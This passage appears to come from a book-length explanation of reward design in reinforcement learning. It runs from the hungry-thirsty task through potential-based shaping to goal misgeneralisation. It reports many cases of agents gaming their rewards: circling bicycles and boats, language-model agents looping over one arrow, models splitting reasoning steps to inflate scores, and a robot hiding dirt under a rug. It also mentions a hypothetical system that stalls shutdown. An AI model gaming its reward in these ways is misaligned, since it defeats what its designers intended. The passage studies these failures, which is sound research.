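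In some of their simulations, the evolved evaluations were accurate enough for learning to improve behaviour, but they also tended to differ from the real effects on fitness in systematic ways. Many of these distortions helped the creatures, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn, so an inaccurate evaluation can be more useful than an accurate one.

### The hungry-thirsty task

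In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto designed a small task that shows how a useful distortion works. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid, and walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These corners stay the same throughout a life but vary from one life to the next.

The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one time step. After it drinks, its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each later step. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The designers count only the steps on which the agent is not hungry and give no credit for drinking.

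An agent that knows the way, drinks, and then walks straight to food five squares away has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it gets thirsty. In the worst case, where the food is sixteen squares away, the chance is about 19%. An agent that knows nothing has to find the water, drink, and then find the food in time, all by accident.

The agent learns by *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

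Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

The obvious reward is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, which is what the designers count. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They ran each agent for 75,000 steps and counted the steps it spent not hungry.

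The obvious reward did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest this was because it can't be negative. The agent's estimates start close to zero, so a small negative reward makes whatever it has just tried look worse than what it hasn't tried, and it explores more. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect. A function with one value for being hungry and another for being fed can include a negative value, and the best of these functions did better.

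The best function overall also took thirst into account. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less per step when it was also thirsty. Every function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had a penalty for being thirsty while hungry, and results were best when that penalty was 0.04.

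The penalty helps because it lets the agent learn the value of water early. Without it, the first drink doesn't change the reward. The agent must first find food while it isn't thirsty, and the update then spreads the value of that reward back towards the water one step at a time. With the penalty, drinking raises the reward on the next step. If the agent stays hungry, one drink is worth about 0.37 in total after discounting, which is less than the reward for a single successful bite. So the agent has a reason to drink but no reason to stay at the water, where it would keep collecting −0.01. Some of the other functions made water so rewarding that agents were hardly ever thirsty but did not eat often enough.

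The best reward function would be absurd as a description of what the designers want. It gives a fed agent a higher reward for being thirsty, although thirst stops the agent from eating again. Singh and colleagues left the fed states out of their analysis of the thirst penalty because those states occur so rarely. The function's values came from a search for what worked, and some may have no deeper explanation.

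### The reward design problem

Singh and colleagues put this in a general form, now known as the *reward design problem*. It has five ingredients:

- a particular learning agent A
- a set R of reward functions that the agent could have
- a distribution over the environments E in which it might live
- the history h of everything that happens while A learns in E with a reward function r
- a fitness function F, which gives each history a score

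The problem is to find the reward function with the highest expected fitness:

r* = the r in R that maximises the expected value of F(h)

The expectation covers the choice of environment and the chance events in the agent's life. Evolution can be seen as a search for r*, with reproductive success as F. For an engineer, F is the true objective, or at least a trusted measure of success, and r is the evaluation function built into the machine. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later used the idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* to describe the evolutionary pressure for rewards that work across many environments.

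The reward r* can differ from F. But if F is a sum of scores for individual steps, and the agent is a perfect learner that immediately finds the behaviour with the highest total, then no other reward can do better than F.

A real learner makes mistakes first, and those mistakes count in F. It may also run out of time before it finds the best behaviour. The value of a reward r therefore depends on what this particular learner does with it over its whole life. A reward that quickly guides the learner to decent behaviour can score higher than one that would eventually lead it to perfect behaviour, which is how penalising thirst can reduce hunger.

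The best reward also depends on which environments the agent might face. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lives with two boxes. To eat, it must open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function found in a search of over 54,000 makes being hungry slightly less unpleasant when the agent opens a box. The agent spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and is ready to eat as soon as food appears.

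An agent rewarded only for eating has to start learning about boxes at step 10,000. But the agent with the better function would keep opening boxes even if the food never came. That function is good because it does well on average over the lives that Singh and colleagues used.

### What happens when the learner changes

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises that rewards should tell an agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A thirst penalty breaks that rule, and Barto was one of the three people who found it. Practitioners break it all the time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 22 of 24 practitioners surveyed said that they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does and change the reward.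 (Adding rewards for steps towards a goal is called *reward shaping*.)

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward found in this way would suit any other learner. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions on a version of the hungry-thirsty task with lives of 200 steps, and ranked the functions. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

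One reward function, for example, gave −1 in every state except being neither hungry nor thirsty, which earned 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents spent roughly 47 of every 200 steps not hungry, compared with about 6 when the discount factor was 0.99.

Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tried 107 reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Only the results for PPO and A2C agreed noticeably, with a tau of 0.25. The most extreme function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, averaged over ten trials each. When they repeated this comparison thirty more times, the gap remained, but DDQN's average was probably between 95,000 and 183,000. The original figure was partly luck, an example of regressional Goodhart.

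The results also weaken the claim that scoring thirst helps. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the designers' own measure, which gave 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry. For Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, the best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for being fed, and did not score thirst. Booth and colleagues did not include −0.01 among their possible values, so this search never tested the best function from 2009. Still, scoring thirst was evidently less important with shorter lives and different learners. The comparison supports the general claim that the best reward depends on the learner more strongly than it supports the specific claim about thirst.

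### Thirty people write a reward

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to do the job themselves. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed an in-depth course on reinforcement learning counted as an expert, so the group was more experienced than the general public but perhaps less experienced than a professional team.

Each participant had an hour to choose four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 used the six-by-six grid and found it so hard that the remaining 18 got a four-by-four grid.

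All the available algorithms could learn the task from the designers' own count, but 97% of participants added something to it. On average, they tried about four reward functions.

Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward directly from the rules of the grid, so bad luck in training could not affect the results. They called a reward valid if this behaviour kept hunger away as well as the best behaviour under the designers' count. With food and water in the easiest positions, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but in the hardest positions only 14 were. At least 11 people had therefore written a reward that would pass a test in the easiest positions but fail one in the hardest.

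| Reward function | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best in Singh and colleagues' search | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

Participant 23's values look sensible. Being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and the other two states are in between. But when the food is far from the water, these values lead the agent to stay at the water and go hungry. An agent that stays there and keeps drinking receives about 0.5 per step indefinitely. In the worst layout of the small grid, the food is nine steps away. A successful trip gives the agent 0.5 per step on the way there, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, and −0.05 per step on the way back. That averages about 0.5, which is no better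 than staying put, and on six trips out of ten the agent gets thirsty before it arrives. When the food is three steps away, a successful trip averages about 0.7 and most trips succeed, so the same reward produces the right behaviour.

Thinking aloud, Participant 25 ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. 83% of the participants took a similar approach. They treated the reward as a score for how good each situation is, but the agent adds up the scores over time, so a mediocre situation that lasts can be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of the participants mentioned accumulation. One of them, Participant 23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted such a reward anyway.

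In the hungry-thirsty task, everyone knew the true objective and could have typed it in as four numbers, but they replaced it with something worse in an attempt to help. The tidying robot's designers, by contrast, had the wrong idea of what to measure.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, settling on rewards tuned to one learning algorithm. The 22 exclude eight participants who tried only one reward or submitted one that was invalid even in the easy layout. In the clearest case, Participant 20 tried a reward that gave about 28 hunger-free steps per 200 with DDQN, then submitted a different reward that gave fewer than one such step.

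The figure of 15 is less solid than the finding about invalid rewards. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one by a set margin under any of three standard algorithms. That margin works out to only four hunger-free steps per 200. They didn't test the rewards with the participant's chosen algorithm and settings, so we can't tell whether a reward was tuned to that algorithm or was just a poor choice.

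They advise writing two reward functions. One states the task and is used to judge the result. The other helps a particular algorithm learn, and engineers should treat it as a setting to adjust when the algorithm changes. This would not prevent a bad training reward, but it would make one easier to notice, because engineers would no longer measure the agent's success with the same function they used to train it.

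### Letting a program write the reward

Since people are bad at designing rewards, researchers have tried to automate the task. Singh and colleagues' searches were already automatic, but they simply tried every combination on a list. Later methods, known as AutoRL, learn the reward too, sometimes by simulated evolution. Booth and colleagues note that these methods usually settle the reward first and then adjust the rest of the system around it. If the best reward depends on the learner, it would be better to search for both together.

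Designers can also construct a reward without letting an agent try anything. Three decades after the simulated creatures, Littman, Henry Sowerby and Zhiyuan Zhou worked on a method that does this with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints. The program looks for rewards that an agent can learn from quickly, under constraints that keep the correct behaviour the best one. This rules out the kind of mistake that Participant 23 made, but it requires a full description of the environment and of the right behaviour, which designers rarely have outside small examples. Booth and colleagues add that the three had mostly tested learning speed with a single Q-learning algorithm, so the speed may depend on the learner as well as the reward.

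Language models can now write and revise rewards. In Eureka, introduced by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 receives the code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and writes several candidate rewards as code. The system trains an agent with each candidate, picks the most successful, and gives GPT-4 a summary of the training to help it write a better batch. On 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time. This is still trial and error, but it is much faster and involves far more trials. If the results on the hungry-thirsty task carry over, a reward chosen this way may also be tuned to the algorithm used to test it.

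*Reward function design*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a more basic objection to relying on search. If every reward function under consideration would lead to a dangerous machine, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. The post calls such a set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". It accepts that a good design may have settings that can only be found by trial and error, but argues that somebody first has to find a set of options that includes good ones.

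All of these searches need an F to choose the winner. In the hungry-thirsty task, F is a simple, undisputed count. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure is hard to write down for many tasks, and that their method would not easily apply to them. For the tidying robot, a program could test thousands of rewards overnight, but if it picked the winner by the share of bare floor, it would choose the reward that makes the robot pack the trains away fastest.

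## Rewarding steps toward a goal: the circling bicycle and a three-state example

Participant 23's reward function gave the agent points for not being thirsty, which mattered only as a step towards eating, so the agent could stay at the water and go hungry. AI researchers call a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake a *terminal goal*, and one it pursues because it leads to something else an *instrumental goal* or subgoal. Designers often reward instrumental goals on purpose, because an agent that gets no reward until it finishes a long task may never finish it by luck, and so never learn that finishing is rewarded.

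In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first attempts. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

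Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes a bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres back. If the designers give a point for each metre gained and subtract nothing for each metre lost, every lap earns about 60 points, and the agent can ride any number of laps.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes similar circling by an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat game that most people understand as a race. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it turned in a large circle, knocking each one over just as it came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong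 way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the boat's circling to badly designed reward shaping. That explanation fits the bicycle well but the boat less well. Shaping rewards are supposed to supplement a reward for the real goal, and CoastRunners had no such reward, because the whole score came from the targets.

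An agent can settle into a loop even when the intended behaviour would earn more reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a simple grid game called Boat Race into text. The boat earns reward for passing arrow tiles in the right direction, and its designers want it to complete laps. They trained four language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on this reward, and all four settled into stepping back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points this way and scored close to 0 on a hidden measure of completing laps. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without this training and earned about 24 points. The four trained models found the loop first and never tried a lap.

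### Paying for progress without changing the goal

A year after the bicycle, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designers give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

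Here γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, the potential works like height on a hillside. The agent gains a point for each metre it climbs and loses one for each metre it descends, so a walk that ends where it began earns no net points. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state this as the rule that the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero.

Klassen's slides apply the rule to a short track. The bicycle loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If designers add 3 points for each step forward, the bicycle gains 2 points when it steps forward and loses 1 when it steps back. Each back-and-forth therefore gains 1 point, so a bicycle that repeats it for long enough collects more than the 100 points at the goal. If designers instead assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track, a step forward still gains 2 points, but a step back loses 4. Each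 back-and-forth then loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

To see why this works in general, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential except the last. After *n* steps the total is

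γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If γ is below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking, with the same margins between them, and the best policy is still the best.

The proof has several conditions:

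- **The potential depends on the state alone.** *HarnessMDP*, discussed below, shows that a bonus for a pattern of actions can change the best policy. Potentials that change over time need extra structure.
- **The bonus uses the agent's own discount factor.** Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designers leave it out of the bonus. Stepping up to a potential of 3 and back down then earns 3 now and costs 3 one step later, which counts as 2.97. The loop makes a profit of 0.03.
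- **The potentials are bounded.** A model with finitely many states guarantees this.
- **If γ is 1, the task must end.** Every policy has to reach a final state with certainty, and the agent can earn nothing more there.

Designers need to choose the potential of endings carefully. Suppose a bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, its potential is minus the distance in metres, and γ is 1. If it falls over 10 metres from the goal, it has collected 90 points in bonuses, and if it falls at the start, it has collected none. If the bonuses stop there, the designers have rewarded falling over near the goal. Giving every ending a potential of 0 fixes this. The fall 10 metres from the goal then adds a last bonus of 10, the fall at the start adds 100, and both rides total 100. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on controlling the software around language-model agents, includes a zero potential at the last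 step in its version of the theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse, that any other bonus may lead to a worse policy unless the designers know more about the environment. The thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found in the hungry-thirsty task still helped, even though it isn't a difference of potentials. But its success depended on that task and that learner, whereas a bonus based on a potential is safe in any environment that meets the conditions.

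A good potential is an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 point per step, and each attempted move succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and is otherwise replaced by a random move. The potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. An agent eight squares away has a potential of −10 because it will lose roughly 10 points getting there. In another grid, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, the potential is −20 after two flags and −12 after three. The agent therefore gets a bonus of 8 for the third flag, which rewards the subgoal without making it worth pursuing for its own sake.

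The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains that an agent that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but has the potentials added to its initial estimates. So a potential is effectively a first guess at the value function, which the agent can correct with practice, whereas an ordinary bonus becomes part of the goal.

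### A three-state example

An estimate of value is therefore the best thing to use as a potential. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show by example that substantial harm can result when the same estimate becomes part of the reward, because an agent that earns points in the states people value may do a task very differently from how a person would.

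A freelancer with an AI assistant is a good example of this abstract model. On an ordinary day, the *common* state, nothing happens and the reward is 0. If the assistant looks for work, there is a small chance ε ("epsilon") of an interview the next day. An interview is the *instrumental* state, with a reward of −1 because the freelancer hates interviews. The assistant can then accept the contract, which leads to the *terminal* state and a large reward M, or arrange another interview for the next day. After a contract, the freelancer returns to ordinary days. The assistant's task is to maximise the average reward per day over unlimited time.

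Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An assistant that always moves on spends an average of 100 days in the common state, then a day at an interview and a day on the contract. It earns 99 points over this 102-day cycle, or about 0.97 points per day. This agrees with the paper's general formula for the best average, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

Now suppose the designers notice that every contract starts with an interview, and they give the assistant 5 points for each interview day instead of subtracting 1. The intended cycle earns 105 points in 102 days, about 1.03 a day. Arranging interviews forever earns 5 a day, so the assistant never accepts a contract. The freelancer's true average is then −1, the lowest possible in this model.

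| What the assistant earns for an interview day | Average from interviews for ever | Average from the full cycle | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the true reward) | −1 | 0.97 | Full cycle |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Full cycle |
| 5 | 5 | 1.03 | Interviews for ever |
| −1, plus a potential of 5 | −1 | 0.97 | Full cycle |

Even under the faulty reward, a contract earns twenty times as much as an interview, but contracts can take up at most one day in 102, while interviews can take up every day. If an interview earns *x*, the two policies tie when *x* = (*x* + 100)/102, which gives *x* = 100/101, or about 0.99. Any higher reward for an interview makes the assistant stay. The break-even point falls as contracts become rarer. With ε at 0.001, it is about 0.1, a thousandth of the reward for a contract. With ε at 0.5, it is about 33, so a reward of 5 for an interview does no harm.

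In the last row, the assistant gets the same encouragement in the form of a potential, which is 5 in the interview state and 0 in the other two. The assistant gains 5 when an interview begins, nothing when it arranges another, and loses 5 when it moves on to the contract, so the bonuses cancel over every cycle. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover this model, which has neither discounting nor an end, but the telescoping argument still works. However long the assistant runs, its bonuses add up to the potential of its latest state minus that of its first, which is never more than 5. Averaged over an unlimited number of days, the bonuses come to zero, so even a potential of 5,000 would be harmless.

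### How little confusion it takes

Marklund and colleagues call the error *conflation* of reward and value. A proxy reward r̂ conflates them if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward, V* is the value of a state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. In this model, which doesn't discount, V* measures how much better off the agent is for starting in one state rather than another.

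If the value of an ordinary day is set at 0, an interview is worth about 97.06 and a contract about 99.03. The reward is −1 for an interview and 100 for a contract, but their values are almost equal because an interview is one step away from a contract. A proxy made of 97% reward and 3% value gives an interview about 1.94 points. The full cycle earns about 1.00 a day under this proxy, so the assistant stays at interviews. This starts to happen when value makes up a little over 2% of the proxy.

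Their first theorem generalises this. However small the degree of conflation, the assistant will stay at the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect trouble in other environments where the agent can't often visit some high-reward states, and where there are other states it can visit as often as it likes that have a high value but a reward well below average.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

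In 2016 OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Marklund and colleagues explain how feedback can also introduce this kind of fault. They imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice could mean that she likes vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. It could also mean that she dislikes them but is thinking of her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

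The common method of learning a reward from people's comparisons of two short clips of an agent's behaviour assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the higher total. But a person can also consider what will probably happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value V* of the clip's last state to the sum of the rewards before it.

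Two clips begin on the same ordinary day. One ends with another ordinary day and the other with an interview. A freelancer who hates interviews will still prefer the second, since a contract is likely to follow. The learning method does not account for what happens after the clip, so it treats the preference as a reward for the interview itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with one-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. Under this reward, the assistant in the example would earn about 97 a day from interviews and about 1.9 a day from the full cycle.

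No real dataset would give an accurate estimate of that 97, because in Marklund and colleagues' model of choice, a gap that large would make people choose the ordinary day about once in 10⁴² comparisons. But the failure doesn't require an accurate estimate. If the method correctly learns that a contract is worth about 2 points more than an interview, the assistant stays at interviews once the method scores them more than about 0.02 points above an ordinary day. With longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect the method to learn a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

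They cite a real case from Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent can collect the reward for completing the level only once, because the level then ends, but it can stay on the ladder. It learned to remain at the top rung indefinitely. Here the learned reward included a score for the ladder, but an agent can also learn to pursue a subgoal that was never rewarded, as a later game agent did with keys.

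In another example, a hypothetical one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and its reward is learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then build up to longer periods. The learned reward may give credit for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist can earn more reward by repeating the first exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues also imagine people who want a system to shut itself down. If the system is rewarded for steps toward shutdown, it has an incentive to keep taking those steps without ever finishing.

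They acknowledge that the first theorem covers only the three-state model, and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They also accept that a company would notice the therapist's repetitions and correct them, though it might then have to correct the next subgoal, and the one after that.

Better methods could separate what people want from how they expect to get it. Marklund and colleagues mention work by Bradley Knox and others on the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. A reward equal to the exact advantage preserves the best policies. This follows from the theorem about potentials, because using V* as the potential turns the true reward, on average, into the advantage. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly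 in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes using preferences to train a potential instead of a reward. The preferences come from a small AI model that compares pairs of images from a task. A potential should measure how near the agent is to success, so the method works as intended if the model picks images for that reason. But it still needs a separate reward for finishing the task, and designers usually turn to preferences because they don't have such a reward.

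### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Companies and researchers now train language models on problems with long solutions, where scoring only the final answer gives little guidance. A *process reward model* scores each step. If the scores are added or averaged like ordinary rewards, a correct step earns credit whether or not it helps solve the problem.

Models rewarded for individual steps have behaved much like the circling bicycle. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 60% of its weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the average score of its steps. The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. If a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, 75% of its steps are correct. Splitting each correct step into ten raises that to about 97%, even though the mistake remains. Under a different scoring rule, which had no penalty tied to the number of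 steps, solutions shrank to a single step. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that under two existing kinds of step-level reward model, the score rose quickly while the model's output became repetitive and its accuracy fell.

One response is to penalise the loop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. A correct answer earns 1, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and other answers earn credit for their steps. Because models repeat easy early steps to collect that credit, an AI judge checks for circular reasoning, and a wrong solution that contains it loses 0.3. The penalty only helps against repetition that the judge detects. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit. It also reports a more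 general remedy. If a partial solution is valued by the lowest of its future step scores rather than their sum, ten easy steps earn no more than one.

Rewarding each milestone only once also prevents endless repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route an agent prefers. A single bonus for crossing a bridge, for instance, could make a bicycle take a longer route. The paper studies rewards written by language models, the kind of method Eureka introduced, and claims no guarantee for them because they need not take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *HarnessMDP* takes the simplest safe option in its experiments, setting the potential to zero everywhere and rewarding only the quality of the final result.

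### A cleaning robot with a rug

Shaping with a potential preserves the optimal behavior under the designers' original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small test in which the score deliberately differs from the goal. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and this count starts at 20 and can reach at most 24. The true objective counts only deliveries to the bin.

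Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered every patch of dirt it stood on, and the other always took dirt to the bin. Their average final scores from the sensor were 24.0 and 23.9, but the first policy delivered no patches and the second delivered an average of 3.6.

Osei then trained a neural network on one fixed layout. Its reward was the change in the sensor's count, plus a potential-based bonus for moving closer to the dirt or the bin, which Osei had added to help it learn. Changes in the count nearly cancel over a loop, as changes in a potential do, so the robot couldn't gain reward by going in circles. Its total depended mainly on how many squares looked clean at the end, and covering a patch with a rug raised that number as much as delivering the dirt to the bin. After 500 training episodes of 40 steps each, the robot covered two patches,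 delivered none and finished with a count of 23, within one point of the maximum.

The proposed fix adds a penalty of 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Osei multiplied this penalty by 2 and subtracted it from the reward, so covering a patch earned 1 and lost 2.

| | Trained on the sensor | Trained with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
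| Patches delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

Osei also proves that, in this grid, the rise in the sensor's count equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. Each delivered patch adds 1 to both the count and the deliveries, while each covered or undelivered patch adds 1 to both the count and the cost. If designers could cap the cost at some number K, deliveries would never fall more than K short of the rise in the count. This cap is untested, and a robot that did nothing would satisfy it.

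Some of the reported totals disagree with the paper's account. For the robot trained with the penalty, the count rose by 3, with two deliveries and a penalty of 1. It covered nothing, so the penalty must come from dirt it was still carrying at the end, although Osei writes that its final policy was free of abandonment. For the other robot, Osei reports a rise of 2, but the count went from 20 to 23, a rise of 3.

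The two robots also differed in more than the cost. The second had 800 practice episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which Osei describes only for that robot. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level even with the cost still in place. So the demonstrations were probably essential to the two deliveries, though the cost may explain why the robot stopped using the rug.

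Osei stresses that the robot never receives the true objective during training. But the proof shows that anyone who can measure both the count and the cost can subtract one from the other to get the exact number of deliveries. The designers could do this because they had built the grid and knew both ways to cheat. In a real flat, they would need a sensor that detected every rug the robot put over dirt and every other hiding place.

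## A game agent that went on collecting keys it did not need

In the last section, an assistant kept arranging interviews because its designers gave it points for them. An agent can also keep pursuing a means when its designers reward only the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play simple video games, using rewards that matched what the designers wanted, and then changed the levels. The agents still played skilfully but pursued something other than the reward.

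One of the games is a maze with keys and chests. Matthew Barnett had suggested the idea in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built the game by adapting an existing one. The agent picks up a key by walking onto it. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the agent loses the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the two numbers. With 5 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open another chest, so collecting every key it can find is a good strategy. With 10 keys and 5 chests, any key after the fifth is useless.

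On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the displayed keys, and left chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't count how often it happened. They plot the average return, which was much lower on the test levels than in training, but an agent that got stuck in unfamiliar mazes would also have a low return. Their discount factor was 0.999, so spending 50 steps on useless keys lowers the value of the last chest by only about 5%.

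On new levels, the key collector kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent that had lost its skills might bump into walls instead. A more powerful agent with a misgeneralised goal could do more damage than an incompetent one.

The key collector also differs from a reward-hacking agent because it does badly by the measure that trained it. Marklund and colleagues describe a reward-hacking agent in the Atari game *Private Eye* that moved left and right beneath a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. The learned reward it was trained on gave it points for this.

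Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for telling a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. It compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is trying to maximise some reward function, though not necessarily the right one. The second is that the agent is a *device* that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. An agent misgeneralises if its reward on the new levels is low and the first explanation makes its path more probable, on average, than the second does.

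They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to where the goal used to be, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 for the goal-seeking explanation and 30 for the device explanation, which makes the goal-seeking explanation about eight million times more probable. For paths that mostly wandered at random, they were 72 and 69, which favours the device explanation. But a script generated these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The claim that the key collector has a goal is based on watching it play rather than on this calculation.

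### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

"Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies in every situation that training includes. More training in such an environment cannot favour the right goal over the wrong one. What the agent learns then depends on its inductive bias, as it did with the labelled smiles.

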